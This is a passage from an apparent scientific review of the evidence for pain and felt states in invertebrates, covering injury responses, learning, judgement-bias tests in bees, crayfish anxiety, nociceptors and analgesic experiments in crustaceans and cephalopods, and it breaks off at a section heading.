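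Researchers could also combine the two markers. They could immobilize the leg that a cricket normally uses and see whether it found another way to protect the antenna, or offer food at the same time and see how much grooming it gave up as the food improved. If the grooming were a fixed reflex, the cricket should not find another way, and better food should not reduce its grooming. Passing both tests would strengthen the case for pain but not settle it, because a system that ranks priorities without feeling anything could also pass.

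### Insects that ignore their injuries

For decades, the best-known behavioural argument against insect pain was that badly injured insects keep behaving normally. In 1984, Eisemann and colleagues collected examples: an insect with a crushed foot goes on pressing it to the ground as hard as before, a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and male mantises continue to mate while the female eats them. Eisemann and colleagues concluded that pain was very unlikely in invertebrates, with the possible exception of cephalopods. These observations lacked measurements and controls, but some are striking, such as the locust's feeding, since a mammal would hardly keep eating while being eaten.

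The usual reply is that these insects suppress a response they would otherwise make. An animal that is starving, or has its one chance to mate, may do better to ignore a wound, and nervous systems can turn down harm signals when something else is more urgent. This happens in people too. Henry Beecher, an American doctor in the Second World War, found that many severely wounded soldiers reported little or no pain, and nobody infers that soldiers cannot feel pain. But those soldiers were describing a reduction in the pain itself, so a mantis whose response is suppressed may also feel little at that moment. The reply defends the view that insects can feel pain in general, but it doesn't show that the mantis is suffering.

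Mantises are a poor example for another reason. Kenneth Roeder showed in the 1930s that a male can go on mating after losing his head, because clusters of neurons in the abdomen drive the movements and the head normally restrains them. A headless male's behavior therefore doesn't show what an intact male feels. Intact males approach more slowly when the female is more likely to eat them.

Suppression cannot explain away every failure to respond, however. If tending an injury raises the probability of pain, not tending it must lower that probability, at least slightly. In the earlier illustration, where 90 per cent of animals with pain and 45 per cent of those without it tend their injuries, ignoring an injury would be 5.5 times as likely without pain (55 per cent against 10). But suppose that hardly any animal tends a wound while mating, say 4 per cent of those with pain and 2 per cent of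 those without it. Then 96 per cent of mating animals with pain and 98 per cent of those without it would ignore a wound, so ignoring one would be almost no evidence either way. The locust and the mantis are strong evidence against pain only if a hungry or mating animal in pain would normally stop what it was doing.

An injured insect that simply keeps walking is more informative, because it has nothing so urgent to do, but the old claim that insects do this has not held up well. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, burned one foot of black garden ants under anaesthetic and compared them with ants that were anaesthetised and handled but not burned, with 30 ants in each group at each time. Twenty minutes later, 43 per cent of the burned ants and 3 per cent of the others limped. The burned ants spent 9 per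 cent of their time moving, compared with 38 per cent for the others. A day later the burned ants were still less active, but the difference in limping was no longer statistically reliable.

A limp is weak evidence of pain because it may only mean that a damaged foot works badly. But limping does contradict the claim that insects walk normally after an injury, as grooming by bees and crickets does the claim that insects never tend one. To test the reply that busy insects suppress their response to an injury, researchers would have to give the same injury to feeding, mating and idle insects and see whether only the busy ones ignored it.

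## Learning from harm and lasting changes in mood

A cricket with a burned antenna behaves differently for a few minutes, and an ant with a burned foot does so for hours. Harm can also have effects well beyond the injured part. The animal may learn what tends to come before the harm, or it may respond differently to everything it meets for a while. Learning about harm is one of the eight criteria. The broader changes, which might count as moods in a person, are not, but many researchers look to them for evidence of sentience.

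### Kinds of learning

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to something harmless that keeps happening. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, but after repeated gentle touches the gill hardly moves. After a shock, the slug responds more strongly to touch, which is called sensitisation. The criterion excludes both, because neither requires the animal to connect one thing with another.

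In classical conditioning, an animal learns to connect a previously meaningless signal with something that matters to it, such as food or a shock. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) describes early work by Eric Kandel's laboratory, in which this kind of training with an unpleasant stimulus strengthened a set of defences in sea slugs. They withdrew the head and siphon, released ink, crawled away and fed less. Trace conditioning, which leaves a gap between the signal and the outcome, is harder, but honeybees can learn to associate a smell with sugar this way.

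Dockendorf and Burrell (2025), in *Injury alters sensory, motor, and integrative elements underlying operant conditioning*, tested instrumental learning in medicinal leeches, which avoid light. They put each leech in a bright dish joined to a dark one by a passage covered in gravel. Over five trials the leeches reached the dark dish progressively faster, and they were still quicker two hours later. In earlier maze experiments, shocked earthworms had left a chemical warning in one arm, and researchers had mistaken the worms' avoidance of that arm for learning. Dockendorf and Burrell therefore gave some leeches a fresh arena for every trial, and those leeches also improved. Part of the improvement may still be habituation to the gravel, since the leeches at first recoiled from it.

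When two colours swap meanings, bees can learn the change, which is called reversal learning. In second-order conditioning, a learned signal acts as the reward or punishment. Christopher Tabone and Steven de Belle demonstrated this in fruit flies in 2011. Flies that have learned to avoid one smell because it came with a shock will then avoid a second smell that was paired only with the first.

### Unlimited associative learning

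The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka think that a combination of these abilities marks the point at which consciousness has evolved. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they call it unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can do all of the following:

- learn about compound stimuli, such as a particular shape with a particular colour and smell, and tell them apart from other combinations of the same features
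- learn about stimuli and actions that are new to it, and not only those to which it already has an inborn response
- learn across a gap in time
- build one association on another, as in second-order conditioning
- revise the value of what it has learned, as in reversal.

"Unlimited" means that such an animal could learn a practically endless variety of things in its lifetime, not that it could learn anything at all.

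Ginsburg and Jablonka collected features that researchers of different schools tend to accept as jointly sufficient for a minimal form of consciousness. These include combining sensations into unified objects, sharing information across the brain, selective attention, holding information over time, assigning value to things, and telling oneself apart from the world. The two argue that unlimited associative learning requires all these features. For example, to learn that blue flowers and minty flowers are good but blue flowers that smell of mint are bad, a bee's brain must combine the colour and the smell, remember the combination until the outcome arrives, and give it a value that later experience can change. Ginsburg and Jablonka took the strategy of looking for a trait that marks a transition from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who wanted one that would show that the transition from chemistry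 to life was complete.

Ginsburg and Jablonka credit unlimited associative learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, and cephalopods. Their list does not include leeches. But an animal without this kind of learning might still be conscious, because they propose it as a sign that the evolutionary transition to consciousness is complete, and the transition would have begun earlier.

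Critics object that all this learning might happen without any feeling. The features on the list mostly describe how a brain processes information, and someone who doubts that a bee feels anything will also doubt that such processing has to be felt. The human evidence only partly supports the proposal. People seem to need awareness of a cue to learn what to do about it, but the evidence on learning across a time gap is disputed. The proposal is at least testable, because showing that people can do the whole range of such learning with cues they never consciously saw would seriously weaken it.

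Doubts about learning as a sign of consciousness go back at least to 1902, when the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel, writing about ants, considered associative memory insufficient to show consciousness. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), Chittka, Skeels and colleagues describe his view and agree that basic associative memory is not enough. Ginsburg and Jablonka also consider basic conditioning insufficient, so this doesn't count against them. But it is a reason not to read much into criterion 7 on its own, since isolated spinal cords can learn that a signal predicts harm.

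### Judgement bias in shaken bees

Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation could go either way. Researchers use judgement bias tests to look for the same tendency in animals. They first train animals to expect something good after one cue and something bad, or less good, after another. Some of the animals then have an unpleasant or a pleasant experience. The researchers then present a cue between the first two and record whether each animal responds to it as it would to the good cue or the bad one. The test was devised for rats, and Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, counts more than 200 studies that have used it since.

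Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, tested honeybees for pessimistic bias. They held each bee in a harness and gave it 12 training trials with two blends of the same two scents. One blend, in a ratio of 1 to 9, came with sugar. The reverse blend came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, a weaker sugar solution. The researchers could tell when a bee expected sugar because it extended its mouthparts. They then shook 78 bees for a minute on a laboratory mixer, to imitate a predator such as a honey badger breaking into the nest, and left 69 unshaken. Within five minutes they began testing the bees with both trained blends and three intermediate ones.

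The shaken bees responded to the sugar scent as often as the others, so they had not lost their appetite. But they responded less often to the bad scent and the blend closest to it. In separate groups of bees, shaking reduced dopamine in their body fluid by about half and serotonin by about two thirds.

Shaken and unshaken bees differed most in their response to the bad scent itself, which was not ambiguous. Many unshaken bees still extended their mouthparts to it, because the task was hard and training was short. Shaking may therefore have made the bees better at telling the scents apart rather than more pessimistic about the uncertain ones. Bateson and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to take this result as evidence of anxiety in a dog or a rat but not in a bee, though they do not claim that the bees had unpleasant feelings. They are right about the test, but the overall case for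 anxiety in rats also relies on rats' brains being much more like ours than bees' brains are.

In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) designed a test that avoids most of these problems. Their bumblebees learned that one screen colour meant a 50 per cent sugar solution in a chamber on one side, and another meant a 30 per cent solution in a chamber on the other. Before each test, the researchers shook 16 of the bees for a minute, trapped 16 under a sponge for three seconds and left 16 alone. They then showed each bee the trained colours and three intermediate ones. Because a bee had to enter one chamber or the other, the researchers could not mistake less eagerness to feed for pessimism.

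Both kinds of stress made bees less likely to choose the side that had held the richer sugar. Procenko and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices, with the colours numbered from 1 (rich) to 5 (poor). The probability of choosing the rich side for colour C is

1 / (1 + e^−(B − C)/σ),

where B is the colour at which a bee is equally likely to go either way and σ measures how noisy its choices are. They estimated σ at 0.56 for all the bees, so stress did not make the choices more random. What moved was B.

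| Treatment | Even-odds colour (B) | Chance of choosing the rich side at the middle colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unstressed | 3.38 | 66% |
| Trapped | 2.68 | 36% |
| Shaken | 2.55 | 31% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the fitted curve, not counted directly. They are hard to explain by a change in appetite. If stress had made the bees value the two solutions equally, B should have moved to 3, the middle of the scale, but it moved further. The bees behaved as if the rich reward had become unlikely. In a separate test, stressed bees also drank as fast as unstressed ones. The bees made no mistakes with the two trained colours, which is evidence against the idea that stress sharpened their discrimination. One weakness is that the experimenter knew which bees had been stressed, both when running the tests and when scoring the videos. Another is the size of the shift, because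 to produce it shaken bees would have to expect the rich reward on only about 6 per cent of trials, after training in which it came on half of them.

### Bumblebees and an unexpected sweet

Solvi, Baciadonna and Chittka (2016), in *Unexpected rewards induce dopamine-dependent positive emotion–like state changes in bumblebees*, looked for the opposite effect. Their bees learned that a flower of one colour held a 30 per cent sugar solution and a flower of another colour, in a different place, held only water. Just before the test, some bees got an unexpected drop of 60 per cent solution. These bees flew sooner than the others to flowers of in-between colours and positions, and went back to foraging sooner after a simulated predator attack. Both effects disappeared when the researchers applied a drug that blocks dopamine.

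The obvious alternative explanation is that sugar increases a bee's appetite. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, point out that the bees given sugar had warmer bodies, which in bees is associated with a stronger drive to forage. Solvi and colleagues had found no difference in flight speed, but Baracchi and colleagues argue that the 61-centimetre arena was too short to detect one in bees, which fly at four or five metres a second.

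Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, proposed a different explanation based on peak shift. Animals that have learned to choose one colour and ignore another often show peak shift, which means they prefer colours on the far side of the good one, away from the bad one. Strang and Muth let bees choose among a range of six colours, including some on the far side. Of their first 20 visits, bees given a drop of sugar made about 1.6 more than the other bees to an in-between colour, but about 1.5 fewer to a colour on the far side, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A bigger appetite should have increased visits on both sides. The sugar seems instead to have reduced the peak shift, and when Strang and Muth changed the training to remove peak shift, the two groups no longer differed.

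These follow-up experiments had only 16 bees in each group, and in one of them the bees learned poorly, so they could have missed a real difference. A changed response curve also doesn't rule out a change in mood, because the curve describes how the bees' choices changed, and a mood might have changed them. But if sugar can shift the curve by acting on learning alone, the result is weaker evidence of a change in mood than it first appeared.

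The basic finding has held up. In 2025 experiments described by Mendl, Romero-González and colleagues repeated it with 24 bees in each group, then confirmed it with 48 in each group in a maze where the bees had to choose between a rich side and a poor side. Bees that had spent 30 seconds with a bee given syrup also became quicker to visit in-between colours, but not if they met in the dark. Mendl accepts this as evidence that a positive state can spread between bees, but leaves open whether they consciously experience it. A drop of strong syrup may also lead a bee to expect more strong syrup nearby, which would make it choose the rich side whether or not it felt pleased.

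### Injured bees that look optimistic

Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025), in *Age and attitude*, found that injured honeybees responded more optimistically in a judgement bias test, whereas they ought to be pessimistic if such tests measure how an animal feels. The researchers punctured the thorax of some bees with a needle, put others to sleep with carbon dioxide for half an hour and left the rest alone, with roughly 130 bees in each group. A day later they trained and tested the bees much as Bateson and colleagues had. Injured and anaesthetised bees were more likely than untreated bees to extend their mouthparts to all three in-between scents. So were bees that the researchers had infected with a gut parasite a week earlier. Bees of an unusually long-lived type were less likely to.

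Kuszewska and colleagues attribute this to life expectancy. Injury, anaesthesia and infection all shortened the bees' lives, and short-lived workers in a colony tend to take on riskier jobs. They suggest that shaking has a brief emotional effect, while a shortened life changes a bee's strategy permanently. The timing makes this plausible, because a bee punctured a day earlier may no longer have been in pain. The same score can evidently reflect a recent scare, a drink of syrup or a shorter life, so an "optimistic" score does not by itself mean that a bee feels good.

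### Bumblebees that roll balls

Play is another possible sign of a positive state. In a 2022 experiment by Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues, bumblebees could walk straight to their food or turn aside to an area with small wooden balls. Many went and rolled the balls, one of them 117 times, without being given any reward. Young bees rolled more than old ones, as expected of play, and bees later preferred the colour of a chamber where they had found balls, so something about the activity was rewarding. The reward may be pleasure, or it may be an unfelt signal that encourages young bees to practise handling objects such as flowers.

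### Anxious crayfish

Fear is a response to a present threat, while anxiety persists without one. To test for anxiety in rodents, researchers use a raised maze shaped like a plus sign, in which anxious animals keep to the enclosed arms. Crayfish prefer the dark, so for a study published in 2014, Pascal Fossat and colleagues built an underwater version with two lit arms and two dark ones. Ordinary crayfish spent more time in the dark arms but also explored the lit ones. Crayfish that had received electric shocks largely avoided the light.

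Injecting unshocked crayfish with serotonin had a similar effect. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug used to treat anxiety in people, removed the avoidance. Baciadonna and colleagues report that later work found the same pattern in crayfish harassed by other crayfish, and that either chlordiazepoxide or a drug that blocks serotonin restored their normal behaviour. Fruit flies similarly keep closer to the walls after heat stress, and diazepam, a related drug, reduces this.

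The shocks caused a change in the crayfish that lasted after the shocks ended and affected how they explored a new place. Their avoidance of light was not a reflex response to the shocks, which had stopped before they entered the maze. Nor had they learned that light was dangerous, since it had never harmed them. The drug results are weaker evidence of feeling than they may seem. They suggest that crayfish and people share some of the chemistry that regulates caution, but a drug can weaken a response without relieving pain. Morphine weakens reflexes even in a rat's severed spinal cord, where there is presumably no pain to relieve.

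### An injured leech

Dockendorf and Burrell built their gravel passage to test how an injury affects a leech beyond making it flinch. They pierced the rear sucker of 14 leeches with a pin, waited half an hour, and gave them the same five trials, with a memory test two hours later. They repeated the trials and memory test 6 and 12 days after the injury.

| What they measured | Day of injury | Day 6 | Day 12 |
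|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to light touch | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Speed of escape from dim light | Much faster | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| Improvement over five trials | None | Present | Present |
| Memory after two hours | None | None | Present |

On the day of the injury, the injured leeches also spent less time crawling than uninjured ones but swam for a few seconds in each trial, although the water was only a centimetre deep and they had to tip onto their sides to swim. They spent as much time exploring as before, but less of it on the open dish and more on the gravel. That shift was still there on day 12.

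A general increase in sensitivity does not explain this well. Injured leeches were more sensitive to touch, so they should have been slower to cross rough gravel, but on the first trial they crossed it faster than uninjured leeches. Their avoidance of light also returned to normal while their skin was still sensitive. Dockendorf and Burrell suggest that an injured leech is easier prey and does best to hide until it heals, and that the urgency of hiding left less attention for learning.

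The learning result is less secure than the rest. Injured leeches escaped quickly from the start, so they had less room to improve. Dockendorf and Burrell also report no uninjured group that went through all three rounds, so practice may account for some of the recovery.

They conclude that the changes, taken together, are evidence of an "affective-like state" in injured leeches, though they concede that any one change alone might not be. They do not conclude that leeches feel fear as people or even rodents do. They support their conclusion with LeDoux's account of survival circuits, and the coordinated changes do fit that account. But LeDoux describes these circuits as not producing feelings, so the more closely the leech fits his account, the less we need a feeling to explain its behaviour.

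### Lasting states and felt moods

Baciadonna and colleagues list features that separate emotion-like states from reflexes. Such a state outlasts its cause, is stronger when the cause is stronger, carries over to new situations, is positive or negative, and involves the whole animal. They conclude that insects have the core components of these states, and that the best evidence among invertebrates comes from crustaceans and insects such as bees and flies. They also note that few experiments combine behaviour with physiology, and that the only study of judgement bias in fruit flies tested them in groups, where they could influence each other. Of the findings in this section, pessimism in stressed bees is the best supported, because it has appeared in two species and in tests with different weaknesses. The leech result has so far come from only one laboratory.

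Baciadonna and colleagues set consciousness aside, so their conclusion concerns lasting states that organise behaviour. A felt mood would be such a state accompanied by a pleasant or unpleasant experience. The state can probably occur without the experience, as the stress responses of anaesthetised patients during surgery suggest.

Learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape harm it cannot control, may not show that the animal feels anything, because it can occur without a brain. In one experiment, a fruit fly could switch off the heat in its chamber by walking, while a second fly got the same heat whatever it did. The second fly became slower, paused more and was worse at escaping later, which looks like giving up. But Chittka and colleagues note that rats with severed spinal cords and cockroaches without heads also stop trying to escape after shocks they cannot control.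 They add that antidepressants relieve similar states in some intact insects but would be unlikely to work in an animal cut off from its brain. If so, the state in intact insects depends on the brain, but it could still be unfelt. Chittka and colleagues think the various findings together make some form of experience in insects increasingly probable, though not certain.

A harder test would be whether the animal can detect its own state, as the rats that reported anxiety by pressing a lever seemed to do. Researchers could similarly train crayfish to enter one arm of a maze after a serotonin injection and another arm without it, then shock them and see which arm they chose. If they chose the serotonin arm, the state would do more than bias their behaviour, because they could also use it as a signal. They might still detect it without feeling it, as people with blindsight can respond correctly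 to things they do not see.

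## Damage receptors, nerve pathways and painkillers

Limping, grooming and lasting caution after an injury all start with a signal from damaged tissue, which physiologists can trace into the nervous system. The first four of the eight criteria, which concern the nervous system, depend on this work. Elwood points out that a lack of nociceptors would suggest that an animal is insensitive to harm, which would be strong evidence against pain from injury. Having nociceptors is much weaker evidence for pain, because they still work in people under general anaesthetic.

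### How to recognise a nociceptor

Physiologists identify a nociceptor by its threshold. They record a sensory neuron's electrical activity while they press, heat or apply chemicals to the patch of skin it serves. A touch neuron fires at light contact, whereas a nociceptor fires only when the stimulus is strong enough to threaten damage. After an injury, many nociceptors become sensitised, so weaker stimuli make them fire, and some fire when nothing is touching them.

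The best-known insect nociceptors are those of fruit fly larvae. A larva rolls away like a corkscrew when something hot touches it. *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception* (Oikawa, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold for this response as 39 °C. The neurons that trigger it respond to several kinds of harmful stimulus, as many human nociceptors do. After ultraviolet light has injured their skin, larvae also withdraw faster from heat, even heat that is normally harmless. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka), this sensitisation involves some of the same signalling molecules as in people.

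The evidence in crustaceans is thinner. Puri and Faulkes, whose shrimps and crayfish did not groom after contact with acid, also recorded from the nerve of isolated crayfish antennules, the smaller pair of antennae. Elwood reports that they found no consistent response to strong acid or caustic soda. Neurons in the larger antennae responded to hot water but not to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?* notes that capsaicin triggers nociceptors in mammals and in some other invertebrates. Crayfish may simply lack a receptor for that chemical.

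Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, had more success with living shore crabs. They paralysed 20 crabs with an injection, cut a small window in each shell, and placed electrodes in the brain or in the connective joining it to the leg ganglia. They then applied acetic acid to the eyes, antennae and joints, or pressed them with hairs that exert a known force. They recorded 121 responses to acid and 34 to pressure. Mussel juice produced none, which suggests that the nerves were not just responding to taste. The eyes and antennules reacted to acid as weak as 0.1 per cent, and the legs, claws and larger antennae to 1 per cent.

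The pressure results are harder to interpret. The eyes and leg joints responded to a force of 0.008 grams, whereas Kasiouras and colleagues cite thresholds of 0.1 grams in fish and 0.6 grams in humans. Nociceptors should have high thresholds, so such light contact may well have activated ordinary touch receptors, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell. Their electrodes also recorded many neurons at once. The responses to acid are therefore good evidence that crabs detect a harmful chemical, but nobody has yet shown that any individual crab neuron responds only to harmful stimuli.

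The evidence is clearer in cephalopods. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues) describes neurons in the squid's fin that fired only when a filament pressed hard enough to damage the tissue. Crushing part of the fin sensitised these neurons, and a local anaesthetic prevented this. *Arm injury produces long-term behavioral and neural hypersensitivity in octopus* (Alupay, Hadjisolomou and Crook, 2014) reports that an arm injury made neurons in both the injured and uninjured arms overexcitable for at least 24 hours. Sensitisation is more widespread in squid, where it reaches the other side of the body. Schnell and colleagues suggest that this may explain why injured squid become warier in general but do not tend their wounds.

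Pieroni, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris*, searched for octopus versions of genes involved in nociception in other animals and identified 51 candidates. Because octopuses are hard to modify genetically, the researchers tested nematodes with faults in the matching worm genes, and picked out 19 genes for further study based on how the worms responded to acid. This suggests, indirectly, that octopuses have the molecular parts for nociception, but the genes may have different functions in octopuses than in worms.

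### Arms that withdraw without a brain

An octopus arm can respond to harm without the brain. In experiments by Hague and colleagues, severed arms quickly pulled away from pinches, fresh water and acetic acid, but not from gentle touch or seawater. Cutting the nerve cord inside the arm stopped the response. In an older experiment, severed arms also withdrew from food treated with bitter quinine.

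The severed octopus arms presumably felt nothing when they withdrew, so withdrawal is as poor evidence of pain in an octopus as it is in a rat. The octopus is the more extreme case because its arm cords contain about 300 million neurons. Researchers need to find out which signals from the arms reach the brain and how the brain responds.

### From the arm to the brain

Robyn Crook, a neurobiologist at San Francisco State University, injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm in tissue from freshly killed pygmy octopuses and recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The nerves stayed active for more than 30 minutes, until an injection of lidocaine at the same spot quickly silenced them. Since Crook had cut the arms from the head, these recordings show what signals the brain would receive but not how it would respond. The shore crab recordings, by contrast, include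 some from electrodes in the brain itself.

According to Schnell and colleagues, only about 140,000 nerve fibres carry sensory information from an octopus's arms to its brain. The arms must therefore process and condense much of this information first, and nobody knows how much detail about an injury reaches the brain. No one has traced a nociceptive signal as far as the vertical lobe, the octopus's main centre for learning and memory. Schnell and colleagues have high, but not very high, confidence that such a pathway exists, because the brain's lobes are so well connected.

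*Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which blinded octopuses used one arm to tell apart two objects by touch, one paired with food and the other with a mild electric shock. Within a few trials, they pushed away the object paired with the shock. After researchers removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses kept accepting that object despite the shocks. Octopuses therefore need the brain to learn to reject the object, though not to withdraw an arm. But the operation also removes the main centres for memory, so these octopuses may have felt every shock without being able to learn from it. It is equally possible that octopuses with intact brains learn from shocks without feeling them.

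### Descending control

In mammals, neurons in the brainstem also send fibres down to the spinal cord, where they can weaken or strengthen incoming nociceptive signals. Biologists call this descending control. Its effects can be large. Oikawa and colleagues note that electrical stimulation of parts of the midbrain allowed surgery on rats without an anaesthetic. Descending control is one way an animal could ignore a wound while something else is more urgent.

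Until recently, the evidence in insects was indirect. When a jewel wasp stings a cockroach in a ganglion in the head, it takes a stronger harmful stimulus to make the cockroach escape, though the venom may simply make it sluggish. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka also describe fruit flies that jump away from heat less readily when hungry. Headless flies still react to heat, but hunger doesn't weaken their reaction, so the reduction seems to come from the brain. Other reductions may not come from the brain. *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, a review, describes several inhibitory circuits, including one in which serotonin weakens the signal soon after it leaves the nociceptors.

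Oikawa and colleagues found direct evidence of descending control in fruit fly larvae. They studied drosulfakinin, a signalling molecule related to one involved in descending control in mammals. Larvae without a working drosulfakinin gene rolled away from a 42 °C probe sooner than normal larvae, and replacing the gene restored the usual delay. Only two pairs of neurons in the larva's central nervous system make drosulfakinin, and both are in the brain. One of its receptors acts in the neurons that trigger rolling, which are further down, in the nerve cord. In larvae without this receptor, those neurons responded more strongly to temperatures above 40 °C. But the larvae reacted normally to a 38 °C probe, just below the usual threshold, so they were not more excitable in general.

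Descending control is a marker because in people the same kind of control can change how much an injury hurts. It also shows that an animal's brain adjusts its response to harm, so the response is not a purely local reflex. But reflexes and pain can change separately. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka cite experiments in which people's reflexes changed while their reported pain did not, or the reverse. If a larva's brain delays its rolling, this might reduce a feeling of pain, leave the feeling unchanged, or adjust a reflex the larva doesn't feel. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka conclude that descending control makes pain in insects at least plausible, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

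Mammals rely heavily on opioids for descending control, and morphine acts on the same receptors. Insects have no genes for opioid receptors or opioid peptides. They use other molecules, such as drosulfakinin and leucokinin, which hungry flies need to reduce their response to heat. Pieroni and colleagues found no classical opioid receptors in the octopus either, although Schnell and colleagues cite earlier reports of opioid-like molecules and receptors. The octopus does have a receptor that resembles opioid receptors but binds a different peptide, and this may account for some of those reports.

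Insects' lack of opioid receptors is weak evidence against pain, because a system that evolved separately could serve the same function with different molecules. It matters more for interpreting drug experiments. Morphine may have no effect on an insect only because there are no opioid receptors for it to act on, and any effect it does have must come from a different mechanism than in people.

### What a painkiller can show

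Painkiller experiments test whether an animal rubs a wound because it hurts. If it does, relieving the pain should reduce the rubbing. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs* describes two early experiments that found such a reduction. Morphine reduced rubbing and rocking in trout with acid in their lips, and benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, reduced grooming in Barr and colleagues' glass prawns.

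A drug can produce the same result without relieving any pain, in three main ways. First, it may sedate the animal, making it less active overall. Second, it may block sensation at the wound, which would stop an unfelt reflex as well as a response to pain. Third, the drug, its solvent or the injection may have a more general effect, such as stress, irritation or pleasure. Researchers can check for sedation by measuring ordinary movement. They can check for general effects by giving the drug to uninjured animals and the solvent alone to injured ones.

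Blocked sensation is harder to rule out because local anaesthetics work by blocking sensation. Lidocaine, for example, blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to send signals. Schnell and colleagues therefore distinguish between drugs that act on the nerves of the body and drugs that act in the brain. An animal that seeks out a local anaesthetic may only be motivated to stop the nociceptive signal. Seeking out a drug that acts on brain areas involved in pain would be better evidence that it wants to stop a feeling.

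### Norway lobsters and cuttlefish

In *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026) divided 105 Norway lobsters into seven groups of 15. They left one group undisturbed, moved three groups to another tank and back, and gave the remaining three a ten-second electric shock in that tank. Within each set of three, one group received no drug, one received lidocaine in the water at 80 milligrams per litre, and one received an injection of aspirin at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

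Lobsters flip their tails to escape danger. Those shocked without any drug flipped their tails about ten times in ten seconds, while those not shocked never did. The analysis covered 13 lobsters in each group.

| Treatment before the shock | Lobsters that flipped their tails |
|---|---|
| No drug | 13 of 13 |
| Lidocaine | 7 of 13 |
| Aspirin | 3 of 13 |

Sedation does not obviously explain the results. In a pilot study, lidocaine sedated lobsters at 120 milligrams per litre but not at 80, and neither drug reduced general activity in their home tanks. Blocked sensation is a more serious possibility. Kasiouras and colleagues argue that the drugs would have had no effect if the current had stimulated motor neurons directly. That argument is weak for lidocaine, which blocks sodium channels that motor neurons also need. Researchers could tap or startle lobsters in lidocaine to check whether they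 can still flip their tails normally.

The aspirin result is stranger because aspirin works in people by blocking enzymes that contribute to inflammation, and a ten-second shock leaves hardly any time for inflammation to develop. Nobody has studied inflammation in decapods. Lobsters that received aspirin but no shock groomed more than the other unshocked lobsters before the researchers moved them. Both aspirin groups also had more lactate in their blood, which may be a sign of stress. The study had no group that received the injection without aspirin, so the needle or the solvent, which contained alcohol, could have caused these effects. The lobsters were unlikely to be drunk, since each received only about 2 milligrams of alcohol, but the irritation or stress of the injection might have changed how they responded to the shock. The drugs clearly reduced the escape response, but these results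 do not show that they did so by relieving pain.

*Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues, 2022) used better controls. The researchers injected a tiny amount of 0.5 or 2 per cent acetic acid into one arm of young cuttlefish and filmed them for ten minutes. The cuttlefish brushed the injected spot with their other arms, and did so for longer after the stronger acid. Some also received lidocaine at the same spot and time. Control groups received only lidocaine, only seawater, or the same handling and anaesthetic without an injection.

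Lidocaine nearly stopped the grooming. Each acid group had only six cuttlefish, but every animal given lidocaine groomed less than every animal given the same acid without it. The control groups groomed little or not at all. The other arms could still have groomed the injected arm if it was numb, so the lidocaine probably worked by stopping the signal from the acid.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the cuttlefish were aware of the damage, but blocking the nociceptive signal should stop such grooming whether or not the cuttlefish felt anything. Kuo and colleagues also suggest that the cuttlefish may groom because touch weakens this signal. In leeches, repeated activity in touch neurons similarly reduces both transmission from nociceptors and the withdrawal reflex, so rubbing a wound could be useful even to an animal that feels no pain.

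### Crook's octopuses

In an experiment published in 2021, Crook tested whether an injury leaves an octopus in a lasting unpleasant state. Crook used conditioned place preference, in which an animal learns to like a place where something good happened, such as relief from pain. The tank had a grey box in the middle and a chamber at each end, one with spotted walls and the other with striped walls. On the first day, each pygmy octopus explored for 15 minutes while a camera recorded which chamber it preferred.

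The next day, Crook injected each octopus in an arm and then shut it in one chamber for 20 minutes, and later did the same with a different injection and the other chamber. Crook lightly sedated the octopuses for the injections and gave them 15 minutes to recover before they entered a chamber, so they could not simply associate the chamber with the needle. Five to six hours after the training, they explored the whole tank again without any further drugs. Each group had seven or eight octopuses.

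| Injection before the preferred chamber | Injection before the other chamber | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | Saline | Away from the chamber paired with acid |
| Saline | Saline | No reliable change |
| Acetic acid | Lidocaine | Towards the chamber paired with lidocaine |
| Saline | Lidocaine | No reliable change |

Every octopus that received acid groomed the affected spot with its beak for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. Octopuses do not strip their skin after a crush, pinch or cut. Schnell and colleagues think octopuses may do it to release venom after a sting. If so, octopuses can tell what kind of injury they have as well as where it is.

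Crook concluded that octopuses experience pain. In *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience*, a news report for the IASP, D'Angelo (2021) suggested that the experiment may have settled whether invertebrates feel the unpleasant side of pain. The avoidance result is strong because the octopuses stayed away from a chamber they had previously liked, hours after they had last been in it, so this was not a reflex to the acid. Lidocaine did not attract octopuses that had received no acid, which is evidence that the drug is not enjoyable in itself.

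### The missing control group

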